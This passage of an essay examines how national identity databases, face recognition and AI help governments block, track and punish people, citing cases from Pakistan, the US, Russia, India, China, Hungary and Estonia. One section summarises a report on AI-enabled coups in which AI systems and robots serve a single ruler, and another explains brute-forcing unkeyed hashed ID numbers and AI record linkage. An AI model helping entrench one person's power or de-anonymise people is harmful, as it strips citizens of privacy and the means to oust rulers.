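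Politicians have also had their cards blocked. In 2019 NADRA declared Hafiz Hamdullah, a former senator from an opposition party, a foreigner and blocked his card. *Court unblocks ID cards in May 9 case* (Ali, 2026) reports that a court in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa restored the cards of people accused over the riots of 9 May 2023, which followed the arrest of former prime minister Imran Khan. A provincial minister was among the 27 suspects who appeared in court. Courts also block the cards of ordinary suspects, so the case doesn't establish that Khan's supporters were singled out.

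### What Pakistani courts ruled

The Islamabad High Court ruled for Hamdullah in 2021 and held that NADRA has no power to decide who is a citizen. In July 2026 the Lahore High Court ruled that a card cannot be blocked to make a man pay maintenance (Khattak, 2026, *LHC Rules CNIC Cannot Be Blocked Over Non-Payment of Maintenance*). The Supreme Court has stressed how important the card is to a citizen, and the Sindh High Court now cites that judgment when people ask for their cards back.

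These rulings have helped the people who brought the cases, but they haven't stopped the practice. All 195,110 blocks in the Senate's count came after the Hamdullah judgment, and judges ordered a third of them. In one Karachi case, a magistrate had ordered NADRA to block a man's card over a criminal complaint registered in 2012. The Sindh High Court found that NADRA had acted lawfully because it was only carrying out that order.

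In June 2026 the Lahore High Court sided with NADRA on citizenship. It held that an identity card is not conclusive evidence of citizenship (Daily Pakistan's *CNIC not conclusive evidence of Pakistani Citizenship, rules LHC* (2026)) and overturned a trial court's decision to restore a card (Dunya News' *LHC overturns lower court rulings, restores NADRA authority in CNIC cases* (2026)). Yet Pakistanis can do very little as citizens without the card.

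### Living immigrants listed as dead

The US government used a list of deaths in a similar way in April 2025. The Social Security Administration keeps a file of people who have died, which banks, employers and other agencies use to prevent identity fraud. The New York Times reported that officials had added about 6,300 living immigrants to the file. The immigrants had entered the country lawfully under temporary programmes and received Social Security numbers, but the administration had since revoked their status. The agency's acting head, Leland Dudek, told staff that these people's "financial lives" would be "terminated". The aim was to pressure them into leaving the country on their own.

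The White House said everyone in this group was on a terrorism watchlist or had an FBI criminal record, but the group included teenagers as young as 13. The Washington Post reported that a senior technology manager at the agency, Greg Pearre, objected that the plan was illegal and risked declaring the wrong people dead. Security guards escorted him out of the building, and the plan went ahead.

Pearre's case illustrates how a government can need fewer helpers. Deporting 6,300 people would take officers, detention places, aircraft and usually judges. Listing them as dead took an agreement between two departments and a few people with access to the file. Banks and employers had no decision to make, because they had set up their systems years earlier to rely on the agency's list of deaths. Nobody had to tell them these deaths were invented.

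### Russia's draft register

Russian men could once delay military service by staying away from their registered address, because an official had to hand them the summons in person. Parliament ended this in April 2023 with a law it passed in two days. A summons now counts as served when it appears in a man's account on the government services website, or at the latest seven days after it enters an electronic register, whether or not he has read it.

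From then on he may not leave the country. If he hasn't reported to the enlistment office within 20 days of the date on the summons, he also loses the right to drive, take out a loan, register a car or a home, and register as self-employed. The register draws on files from the tax service, the police, clinics, universities and employers. The restrictions follow automatically from the missed date, without anyone having to decide whether he deserves them.

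The state spends much less effort pursuing him, because each restriction gives him a reason to come in on his own. It still needs doctors to examine him and officers to train him. It has also struggled to get the register working. The government began testing it in three regions in 2024 and missed its target of launching it nationwide in January 2025. In the autumn 2025 draft, the armed forces planned to use electronic summonses in only four regions, including Moscow.

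### Two experiments with welfare payments

Governments also cut people off by mistake, as with the pensioners in Haryana recorded as dead. Yet the same kind of technology can get more money to poor people. The best evidence on both effects comes from two large experiments in India by the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar.

*Building State Capacity* (2016) studied biometric smartcards in Andhra Pradesh, a scheme separate from Aadhaar. The state let the researchers choose at random which of 157 subdistricts, home to 19 million people, would get the cards early. In the early subdistricts, workers on the rural employment scheme and pensioners could collect their money from a local agent after a fingerprint check. The researchers compared households in the 112 early subdistricts with those in the 45 late ones.

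After two years, only about half of payments in the early subdistricts went through the new system, but the gains were large even when averaged over everyone there. Workers spent 22 fewer minutes (about a fifth less time) collecting each payment and got their wages six to ten days sooner. Their earnings from the scheme rose by 24% with no increase in government spending, because officials and middlemen stole less. The share of wages that went missing fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41%, and losses from pensions fell by 47%. The economists found no sign that the cards shut people out, and about nine in ten users preferred the new system.

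The trio's second experiment, *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), had a much worse result. It covered subsidised food in 132 subdistricts of Jharkhand, where 15 million people were entitled to rations. In 87 randomly chosen subdistricts, ration shops had to check a customer's fingerprint against Aadhaar before handing over grain.

The checks did not reduce theft. Shopkeepers in Jharkhand stole mainly by giving real customers less grain than they were due, which a fingerprint check can't detect. The average household received as much as before but spent about 17% more in time and money to get it. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand, nearly a quarter of the total, lost 10% of their benefits.

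In mid-2017 Jharkhand began using the shops' electronic records to work out how much grain each shopkeeper should still have in stock, and sent him that much less. Theft fell sharply, but many shopkeepers had already sold the missing grain and passed the cut on to their customers. The economists estimate that between a fifth and a third of what the government saved came from cuts to households' rations. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the policy took effect in all the subdistricts at about the same time, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. The state suspended the policy after a few months of complaints.

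The main difference between the two states was probably how they treated people who couldn't pass the check. Andhra Pradesh kept using the old method to pay people without a card. This made some theft possible, but nobody lost a week's wages because of a worn fingerprint or a missing card. Jharkhand required the check before people could get food, so those with no linked number depended on exceptions, which not all of them received.

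### Getting a mistake corrected

An American wrongly recorded as dead can take identification to a local Social Security office, which corrects the file and gives her a letter for her bank. The agency receives about three million reports of deaths a year and says that under a third of 1% are wrong, which could mean that up to 10,000 living people a year are reported dead. In March 2026 Pakistan's NADRA cancelled about 4.2 million cards at once because provincial records listed their holders as dead (The News, *Nadra blocks at least 4.2m CNICs of deceased individuals*, 2026). At the American error rate, up to 14,000 of those cardholders could be alive.

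People can prove fairly easily that they are alive, but this helps less when the agency has listed an immigrant as dead on purpose, because the officials who made the entry knew she was alive. In Russia, people usually get the restrictions lifted by reporting to the enlistment office, which is what the restrictions are meant to make them do.

A Pakistani whom NADRA suspects of being Afghan has to prove his citizenship, usually with old papers and relatives' records. NADRA's ordinance requires written notice before it cancels or impounds a card, and allows an appeal to the federal government. In practice the dispute goes first to a NADRA verification board. Dunya News' *LHC bars civil courts from hearing direct citizenship dispute cases* (2026) reports that the Lahore High Court has barred people from taking these disputes directly to the ordinary civil courts. Anyone who can afford a lawyer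 can still petition a high court, but the judges often send the case back. In March 2026, the Sindh High Court (2026) heard from Mujeeb ur Rehman, whose own card NADRA had already cleared. His daughter's was still blocked because her details matched an Afghan record, and the court sent the family back to NADRA to contest the block.

High courts can at least make NADRA act faster or reconsider a case. The Sindh High Court told it to deal the same day with the blocked cards of petitioners who were due to fly abroad the next morning. The cards had stayed blocked even though the police case that led to the block had been cancelled. The Peshawar High Court ordered NADRA to reconsider several families' cases and not to hold against them what they had earlier admitted to a verification board, Dawn reported. In July 2026 the same court stopped the deportation of a businessman named Quaid-i-Azam until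 NADRA had checked his citizenship (Aaj News' *PHC halts deportation of man named Quaid-i-Azam over blocked CNIC* (2026)).

NADRA blocked 71,459 cards in the five years to December 2024 and had restored nearly 45,000 of them, or about 63%, after verification. This suggests that the boards are willing to clear people, but also that NADRA blocks many cards before it has good evidence, leaving holders without a working card while it checks.

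Myanmar offers almost no legal safeguards. Nationality For All's *Myanmar* notes that the country has no comprehensive law on digital identity and no general data-protection rules, and Human Rights Myanmar says that appeals against surveillance orders go to bodies that the army controls. People may not know they have anything to appeal. In May 2025, police in Shan State arrested a university student because the database had listed her for "financing terrorism" three years earlier, without her knowledge.

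Corruption is sometimes the only remedy that works. A man in Danubyu township who had lost his identity card told Frontier Myanmar that officials had refused to replace it because they couldn't find an identity number in the database for his grandfather, who died in 1956. Before the records went digital, staff often skipped that check. He paid an immigration officer 250,000 kyat to petition the district office and had a new card within a month.

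## Whether these systems make rulers harder to remove

A ruler can arrest strikers, block identity cards and stop pensions and still lose power. Myanmar's army checks travellers against its database and is still fighting a civil war. The argument that identity databases and AI entrench rulers runs roughly as follows:

1. Rulers who don't lose elections fall when officials refuse orders, when opponents organise unseen, or when colleagues and successors break ranks.
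2. In each case, the ruler depends on people he can't watch closely or can't do without.
3. Complete records, joined by identity number and read by AI, let him watch more of these people and need fewer of them.
4. Rulers will use the records this way, and their opponents won't gain as much from the same technology.
5. Removing a ruler therefore becomes less likely.

The first two steps are common in political history. The third is much more convincing when applied to opponents than to soldiers or ministers, and the fourth is partly a question about evidence.

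### Officials and successors

Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought, argues that AI could replace all three with systems loyal to one person. In one scenario, an army buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has decided which takes priority when they conflict. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

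The argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as planning and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought acknowledges that this is far beyond the AI of 2025. Models have improved greatly since then and can read a whole country's files for very little money, but no ruler has an army of robots that could clear a city square. For now, a ruler who combines an identity database with AI needs fewer clerks, informers and analysts, but still needs armed people to enforce his rule.

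The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession is the key to how long a regime lasts. In extracts from a book chapter, posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China moved towards a market economy after Mao did. Nobody had overthrown either regime from below. The chapter, *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), considers how technology and world government might remove this weakness. In a passage quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork.

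An identity database does little to help a ruler control the people who might replace him, because he already knows who his ministers are. He needs to know what they say to each other, which he can learn from their phones but not from their identity records. Whoever runs the surveillance also becomes a threat to everyone else at the top. Less than four months after Stalin's death, his colleagues arrested Lavrenty Beria, who controlled the secret police, partly because they feared him.

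### Self-censorship

People may give up on opposition before anyone acts against them. The July 2026 Schneier on Security essay *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, drawing on Jon Penney's book *Chilling Effects*, names four things that make people censor themselves: surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority. Each adds to the effect of the others. AI could combine all four by recognising a person who breaks a rule, adding the offence to their official record and immediately telling them.

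The essay's main concern is social change. Same-sex relationships and marijuana went from being illegal and widely condemned, to accepted but still illegal, to legal in many places. That could happen only because some people broke the law and others saw that it did little harm. A new political movement also needs time to grow while few people support it and joining carries some risk.

How much people censor themselves, and for how long, is harder to establish. Penney (2016) found that people viewed 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects less after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. This is good evidence that even people with little to fear will change what they read, but abandoning a protest is a much bigger step than avoiding an article. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance in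 China makes people more compliant in everyday life, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and reassess the risk. A 2026 conference paper, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, attributes the inconsistent findings on this subject to researchers not distinguishing visible cameras, which make people restrain themselves, from systems that identify particular people so that officials can intervene. An identity database matters mainly for this kind of targeted intervention.

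### A model of repression and protest

The fourth step in the argument is that rulers gain more from the technology than their opponents do. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) examines this with game theory. In its model, technology makes it easier both to organise a protest and to prevent one. The government chooses how much effort, r, to put into preventive repression, or stopping an opposition group before it can mobilise. The group chooses how much effort, p, to put into organising. The government stops the group early with probability S(r). If it fails, the group brings down the government with probability G(p). The government therefore falls with probability (1 − S(r)) × G(p).

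When the group organises more, the government has more reason to repress it. But repression makes the group's work more likely to fail, so the group then has less reason to organise.

The table gives results for a simple version of the model with invented numbers. Let S(r) = r and G(p) = p, and let the costs be r²/(2a) for the government and p²/(2b) for the group, so that doubling a or b halves the cost of the same effort. The government's best choice is then r = ap and the group's is p = b(1 − r), which together give r = ab/(1 + ab) and p = b/(1 + ab). The first row uses a = 1 and b = ½, and the others double b, a, or both.

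| | Government stops the group | Group succeeds if not stopped | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 33% | 33% | 22% |
| Organising costs half as much | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Repression costs half as much | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Both cost half as much | 67% | 33% | 11% |

Dragu and Lupu prove that in their model the government always stops more groups, even when the technology helps only its opponents. But the chance that the government falls can go up or down, so easier communication doesn't reliably help either side.

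Mobile phones help both protesters and police. An identity database is closer to the third row, tools that help only the government, because it helps officials find people but does little to help people organise protests. Dragu and Lupu mention face recognition as another tool that may help only the government. In such cases, the model clearly predicts that the government stops more groups, the groups it misses put in less effort, and the government becomes less likely to fall.

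Dragu and Lupu derived this result from a model and did not test it on data. The model treats the government as a single actor, so a general who refuses an order appears only as a higher cost of repression. It also assumes that repression never makes anyone angry enough to join the opposition, though in real life it often does. The model is still a useful warning about human rights statistics, because a state that prevents protests has fewer protesters to shoot, and a low number of killings may therefore hide repression. In *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022), Dragu and Lupu urge researchers to pay more attention to prevention and not only to killings and torture.

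### China's population databases

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) tested a related idea on about 3,000 Chinese counties. Dictators don't know who their most determined opponents are, so they spend money on welfare and other public services to keep everyone reasonably content. If surveillance identifies those opponents, the government can arrest them and spend less on everybody else.

The study examined the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance system that China's police ministry began planning in 1998. In the first phase, the police built local databases with each resident's photograph, identity number, address and household, and connected them to a national network. They also installed identity card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. The study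 therefore covered the use of identity records, but also the internet monitoring tools included in the same phase.

About 40 prefectures, each containing several counties, finished the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between them. After 2005, counties in the early group spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than the others. Two other statistical methods gave 3.6% and 6.9%. The early counties also increased welfare and agricultural spending by less than the others did. This shortfall was about 60% larger than the extra security spending, so the counties had not simply moved money from one budget to the other.

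In the second phase, the police added street cameras, starting in about 660 pilot counties. Xu used a US congressional commission's database of political prisoners, which had 4,531 usable records of detentions from 2006 to 2017. Pilot counties detained about 0.1 more activists per year than other counties, nearly doubling the average of 0.13. The gap had closed by 2017. Police may have already arrested most of the local dissidents, or the dissidents may have learnt to hide, but Xu had no data to tell which. The number of hospital beds and the size of harvests also grew more slowly in the pilot counties than elsewhere.

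Xu had usable arrest data only for the camera phase, so the study can't show whether the identity databases alone led to more arrests. Some of the extra spending may have gone to fighting ordinary crime, and prefectures that finished early may have had more ambitious police chiefs. The spending data also end in 2007, only two years after the databases were ready. The study is still the best evidence that identity records change how a dictatorship treats its people, but it does not measure whether the Communist Party became harder to remove. Xu suggests that surveillance also makes a coup less likely because the ruler needs the army less, but does not test this.

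### Face recognition and the weather

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring political control. It used news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and government contracts with face-recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, local police and other security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more face recognition in the next quarter.

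It is hard to tell whether face recognition prevents unrest, because the police buy it where they expect trouble. Places with more of it might have more unrest even if it were very effective. To get around this, the economists used weather, such as thunderstorms, which affects whether people protest on a given day and which the police can't control. They could then test whether weather that usually goes with unrest had less effect where the police already had more face recognition.

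A one-standard-deviation increase in face recognition reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, or by half where there were also more cameras. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools. Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. This is direct evidence of power concentration, since the state needed fewer patrol officers.

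The companies benefited too. Within two years of a first contract that followed local unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. Some of these products were for commercial customers, so spending on repression also helped fund better AI.

The estimate for face recognition without cameras is only borderline significant in the simplest version of the analysis, though it becomes clearer when the economists account for population. Purchases weren't random, and a police force that buys more software may also be improving in other ways. The economists don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. They also didn't test identity databases separately, which would have been hard because all of China already had identity cards. One police department in Heilongjiang ordered a face-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people, close to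 the population of the whole province. The study therefore measures what face recognition adds in a country that already has a national register.

### Bangladesh in 2024

Bangladesh's surveillance agency, the National Telecommunication Monitoring Centre, had access to identity and phone records. TechCrunch reported in 2024 that officers from two police units had allegedly sold such data over Telegram.

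That July, students protested against a quota that reserved government jobs for descendants of veterans of the 1971 independence war. The state easily found the organisers. Detectives detained six of them, who then appeared in a video calling off the protests. Other students said the six had been coerced, and the protests continued. The UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people died between 15 July and 5 August, and that the security forces had shot most of them. According to Reuters, the army's generals decided on the night of 4 August that soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. The prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled to India the next day after 15 years in power.

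Knowing protesters' names didn't help Hasina much, because the killings brought more people onto the streets than the police could arrest, and a database couldn't make the soldiers shoot. But surveillance is most useful before a movement is large enough to fill a capital city. Dragu and Lupu point out that studying only movements that grow this large makes governments look weaker than they are. Hasina had survived large student protests in 2018, and the police arrested thousands of opposition supporters before the election of January 2024. Surveillance may have helped her then, though nobody has measured how much.

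### Hungary in 2025 and 2026

Hungary is a better test of what face search does in a country where the government can lose an election. Its police could already use face recognition for minor offences punishable by detention, and in 2025 parliament extended this to all minor offences, including jaywalking (Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*). Parliament passed the bill within a day, and the law took effect on 15 April (the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Legislative bullying of protesters* (2025)).

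The same package allowed the police to ban events said to promote homosexuality, and made attending one an offence. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, told the UN that the state could collect the fines as if they were taxes, with no effective way to challenge them. The news site ket.brussels reports that the maximum fine was 200,000 forints, about €500, and that police could match faces in a crowd with the national photo registry. *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*, by the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, explains that the system compares still images, including frames from street cameras, with a government database. The police have a direct connection to it, which the group expects to be fast enough to identify people during a protest.

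Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Hungary* (2026) describes record crowds defying the ban on Budapest Pride, which Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* calls the country's biggest anti-government demonstration in years. The police said afterwards that they would not penalise people for attending. Software could have identified tens of thousands of marchers, but a government facing an election within a year had good reason not to fine them all. The organisers, however, faced criminal proceedings, according to *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* from ECNL, a European group that works on the law of protest and association. It also reports that people saw face-recognition vans at the Pride marches in both Budapest and Pécs.

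In April 2026 Péter Magyar won a landslide victory and ended Viktor Orbán's 16 years in power. Hungary's cameras could identify marchers, but they couldn't reveal how anyone voted. Petitions don't give people the same protection from an identity database as secret ballots. In Venezuela, several million people petitioned to remove Hugo Chávez from office in 2004, and his government put their names into Maisanta, a searchable program that used no AI, and distributed it to officials. Xu cites research that found a 5% fall in these people's earnings and a 1.3-point fall in their employment rate after the list came out.

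Orbán's defeat shows that a government can have face search and still lose an election, though the technology may have kept some people away from protests. Magyar's government has since begun to undo the laws behind its use. On 13 October parliament voted to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from a 2021 child protection law (Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026)), by 139 votes to 51 according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). The wider face-search powers require a separate repeal. ECNL was still campaigning for that after the change of government, and Magyar has the powers Orbán created until parliament repeals them.

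### When the Taliban took over the records

When the Taliban took over Afghanistan in August 2021, they also gained many of the government's records. American forces had spent years collecting Afghans' fingerprints, iris scans and photographs with handheld devices, and The Intercept reported that the Taliban had seized some of the devices. MIT Technology Review described a payroll database for the army and police as more dangerous. It held about half a million records, including the names of recruits' relatives and of the elders who had vouched for them. The database was meant to stop commanders from claiming wages for soldiers who didn't exist, much as Aadhaar was meant to stop people from claiming rations under invented names.

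The UN mission in Afghanistan documented at least 218 killings of former officials and security force members by the end of June 2023, despite the Taliban's promise of an amnesty. This doesn't show that the killers used the databases to find their victims. In many villages, people already knew who had served in the army, and the Taliban also had informers and paper files. The databases would be most useful for identifying someone who had moved to a city where nobody knew him.

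The records did not save the Afghan government that had collected them, because its soldiers stopped fighting. They were potentially much more useful to its successor, which took over a list of the people most likely to oppose it. A fair assessment of an identity database therefore has to consider who might control it in twenty years, because a later government gets the records without having to persuade anyone to enrol, unless somebody deletes them first. Foreign donors, who helped to build the Afghan systems, could require such an assessment before they pay. *RAND warns security biometrics, digital ID can become tools for targeting* (Kimery, 2026) reports a similar recommendation that security agencies should have to justify their need for such technology before they acquire it.

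### Institutions and better government

Many people think institutions matter far more than tools, and plenty of historical evidence supports them. Sweden introduced personal identity numbers in 1947, and its voters have changed the party in power at seven elections since 1976. East Germany had an enormous secret police force, yet its government collapsed within a few months in 1989, once crowds filled the streets and it was clear that Soviet troops would not intervene. On this view, a country can keep an identity register safely if it has independent courts and fair elections, and is at risk without them whether or not it has a register.

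The first half of this is largely right, at least while the courts and elections last. The second half is too strong, because although bad institutions may be the main danger, tools can make them worse. Xu, and separately Beraja and colleagues, compared places within China that had the same ruling party and national laws, and found that the amount of repression or unrest differed where the technology did.

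In *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China* (Hendrix, 2026), Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo describe companies such as Tencent and Alibaba as essential partners of the Chinese state. A ruler who needs fewer clerks may therefore depend more on a few large companies. However, these companies are fewer than the clerks and easier to pressure. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, disappeared from public view for about three months after he criticised China's financial regulators in 2020.

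Another objection is that a state which knows its citizens better can also serve them better. The smartcards in Andhra Pradesh got more money to poor workers, sooner, and a government that does this may well stay in power because people like it. Voters could still remove it, so this isn't entrenchment. In China, by contrast, welfare spending grew more slowly where police had better records. The difference is probably that an elected government needs people's votes, so it gains from paying pensions on time, while a dictatorship mainly needs people to stay quiet. A register built to pay pensions can also be used to keep people quiet if the police have access to it.

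### What a central identity adds to phones and cameras

Identity databases lack most of what a secret police force wants to know about a plot. Even NADRA's family records don't include friends, colleagues or the members of a student society. Phone records show who talks to whom and where they meet, and officials can buy some of this data from brokers. A state can also search for faces without its own photographs, because Clearview AI, an American company, sells police a search engine built on billions of pictures copied from the internet.

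Central identity records still give officials a reliable name to attach to an internet address or a face in a crowd, which is of limited use without one. Xu describes Chinese police combining internet addresses with the population databases to identify people who had posted sensitive material. The records also cover people who have no social media accounts and who leave their phones at home when they protest. This coverage matters more in a country where many people are poor and rarely online than in one where data brokers already have a file on nearly everyone.

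No study has isolated the extra effect of a central register. Researchers would have to compare places with the same phones, cameras and police, some with a register and some without, but governments often introduce these things together. A register probably adds little to a government's ability to detect a conspiracy and more to its ability to identify people at a protest.

A national identity system probably helps a ruler most in punishing opponents after they act. A data broker can tell the police where someone spent the night, but it can't stop her from opening a bank account or getting a passport. Pakistan's National Database and Registration Authority (NADRA) can do that by blocking her identity card. The United States has no national identity database, yet its officials could do much the same to immigrants by adding them to the Social Security Administration's list of deaths. A ruler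 can therefore gain this power without a national identity system, if enough institutions refuse service to people based on one office's records.

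## Technical designs meant to prevent central control

Engineers have tried five ways of limiting the power that identity records give to whoever controls them: keeping agencies' databases separate, giving people a different number in each area of government, using substitutes to hide the national number, letting people carry proofs that nobody can trace, and storing fingerprints only on a card or phone.

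Each design faces three kinds of opponent. A thief has no right to the data and must break in or bribe someone. An official acting within the law already has a password and a permitted reason to search. A government that can change the software can give itself access it lacks today. Designs that stop thieves often do little to limit officials or governments.

### Estonia's separate databases

Estonian agencies each keep their own database and exchange data through X-Road, a system the country has used since 2001. If a benefits office needs to know whether an applicant has a job, its server sends a signed and encrypted request directly to the tax authority's server, and no central machine sees the contents of the exchange. The tax authority's server checks whether the office is allowed to ask and, if so, returns only the answer. Both servers keep a time-stamped record, so neither agency can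 later deny the exchange.

Under Estonia's X-Road system, a thief who breaks into one agency gets only that agency's data, though this can still be a lot. In 2021 a hacker used a faulty service to download about 286,000 people's identity photographs from a state database. X-Road also does not make it hard to link a person's records across agencies, because they all use the same 11-digit personal code. To guard against misuse by officials, Estonia relies on rules about who may request which data and lets residents see who has requested theirs.

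Residents can see this in the Data Tracker, which has been on the state's website since 2017. Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) reports that the tracker covers only 22 databases, because agencies join voluntarily. The justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, says the tracker has helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. In November 2026 the government approved a bill to extend it to about 300 databases, including those of the police and the Internal Security Service.

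### Two thousand bank statements

In July 2025 Estonians learnt how much officials could obtain through such an exchange. The state uses the enforcement register to query banks and freeze accounts. The register replaced an older system on 1 January 2024, and Baltic News' *Justice chancellor* reports that every agency with access to the old system was automatically given access to the new one. Agencies sent banks tens of thousands of queries over the next 14 months. The Chancellor of Justice, Ülle Madise, whose office reviews whether laws and officials respect the constitution, found that the queries had no proper legal basis.

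Via Baltica's *Estonia* reports that the Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU), which works against money laundering, viewed about 2,000 full bank statements, although the law entitled it only to basic account information. Baltic News' *LHV demanding damages of €247 million from FIU over banking data access* reports that one bank, LHV, counts 1,289 such cases among its customers over five years. Its claim comes to about €190,000 per statement.

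Madise objected that a full statement reveals a person's habits, beliefs, whereabouts and social circle. ERR News' *Justice chancellor* explains that in criminal cases, investigators need permission from a court or prosecutor even to find out whom a suspect phoned. The FIU could see everything a person had paid for without such permission, and the person might never know.

Pakosta cut off the FIU and the tax board that summer, and they stayed cut off for more than a year. In Daily Baltic's *Money Laundering Data Bureau seeks powers back from parliament* (2026), the FIU's head, Matis Mäeker, illustrates the harm with the example of €700,000 stolen from Finnish artists and sent to an Estonian account. His staff would have had to tell Finland that they couldn't say where the money was.

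Pakosta also required agencies that still used the register to connect to the Data Tracker by 1 October 2026. The tax board and the bailiffs did so. The police and the Internal Security Service didn't have the software ready, and the ministry suspended their access, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026). The security service has asked the ministry to restore its access for security work, which it says the law exempts from the tracker (Daily Baltic's *Kapo seeks restored access to enforcement register* (2026)).

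Parliament approved a law in October that would let the FIU request statements again. Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026) reports that the FIU must need the statement for a specific case, have no other way to get the information, and record its reasons, and that the data protection inspectorate will review the requests. The finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, called the long interruption disproportionate. At the end of October, the law still needed the signature of the new president, Ülle Madise.

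The suspension was an effective check on the agencies, which wanted their access back but went without it for over a year. But the software had allowed the queries, because the agencies had technical permission to make them. A constitutional watchdog and then a minister intervened to stop them. Politicians also blocked a larger plan that year. President Alar Karis refused to sign a law giving the FIU what the press called a "superdatabase", and ERR News' *Money laundering 'superdatabase' amendment fails to gain a single Riigikogu vote* reports that 70 members of parliament then voted against the unchanged text and none for it. According to the Estonian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, the head of the bar association had complained that nobody had assessed the plan's effect on data protection and that it ignored the EU's AI Act.

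A log is least useful when the law lets officials hide their searches. As introduced in Estonia's parliament in June 2026, the bank-data bill required the FIU to wait five years before telling people about a request for their statement, and to tell them then only if no legal ground for secrecy remained (Riigikogu, 2026). *When Police Searches Stay Hidden* (Teige, 2026) reports that the tracker bill would also let authorities temporarily withhold entries, including to protect criminal proceedings or national security.

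Officials also have to notice what is in the log. In September 2025, police reviewing a gun licence obtained an ambulance crew's notes from the state's health-data centre. *Estonia's Patient Privacy Breach* (Teige, 2026) reports that the centre admitted in November 2026 that it had lacked a sufficient legal basis to supply them. The police force's own review of its data access had missed the case, according to *Watchdog Warns Police Over Patient Records* (Teige, 2026). The National Audit Office is now examining whether anyone can effectively check the FIU's queries afterwards, and it expects to report in the third quarter of 2027, according to *National Audit Office begins audit of FIU data requests* (Daily Baltic, 2026).

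### Austria's separate numbers

Austria makes it harder to link a person's records across agencies by giving each resident a different number in each area of government. A state authority encrypts the person's population register number with a secret key to produce a source number, which ordinary agencies never receive. Software then combines the source number with a code for the area, such as SA for taxes or GH for health, and puts the result through a hash function, a calculation that is practically impossible to reverse. The tax office stores only the final number.

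In a simplified example with small numbers, a resident named Anna has the source number 4,217, and the codes for tax and health are 11 and 23. The rule is to add the code to the source number, square the sum, and keep the remainder after dividing by 10,007.

- Tax: (4,217 + 11)² = 17,875,984, which leaves 3,482.
- Health: (4,217 + 23)² = 17,977,600, which leaves 5,028.

The tax office files Anna under 3,482 and the health service files her under 5,028. Both numbers are calculated from a third, 4,217. Someone who steals both lists can't tell from these numbers that they belong to one person, but someone who knows the third number can calculate both.

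In this example, a thief could also try every four-digit source number until one matched. The real source number has 128 bits, or about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so nobody can try them all. This is why Austria doesn't simply hash a short national number. There are only about 80 billion possible Aadhaar numbers. One good graphics card can compute more than ten billion hashes a second with common algorithms, so it could recover an Aadhaar number hashed without a secret key in less than ten seconds.

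Austrian agencies can still work together. If the tax office needs information from another area, the authority that holds the key can supply Anna's number for that area, encrypted so that only the receiving office can read it. An official who wants to link files by number therefore needs the authority's help, even when the law permits the exchange.

### Whether AI can join the files anyway

Separate numbers give much less protection if both files also contain a name, birth date and address, which are usually enough to link them. Austrian files could often be linked without the name, using sex, birth date and postal district. About one person in 50,000 shares Anna's sex and exact birth date, so in a postal district of 4,000 people, probably nobody else does. In Favoriten, a Viennese district with roughly 220,000 residents, about four others would, and her surname would normally distinguish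 her from them.

Reuters reported in January 2023 that a Dutch hacker had obtained nearly nine million sets of Austrian data and offered them for sale. The data included the full name, sex, address and date of birth of presumably every resident. It came from the agency that collected broadcasting fees, and it could serve as a master list for matching people's records across other stolen files.

AI helps most with linking records when the records are untidy. A language model can compare free text, such as a social worker's note and a hospital letter that describe the same accident. Older statistical methods already worked on tidy files, so there AI mostly saves time for the clerks who reviewed uncertain matches.

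Someone who holds two files can use AI to largely defeat separate sector numbers if both files contain ordinary personal details. The numbers still help in two situations. An official who can see only one file has nothing to link it to. And a file for research or statistics can leave out names, exact birth dates and addresses, so that the sector number may be the only precise identifier left. Doctors and tax inspectors can't work with a file like that because they have to know whom they are dealing with.

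### Aadhaar's substitute numbers

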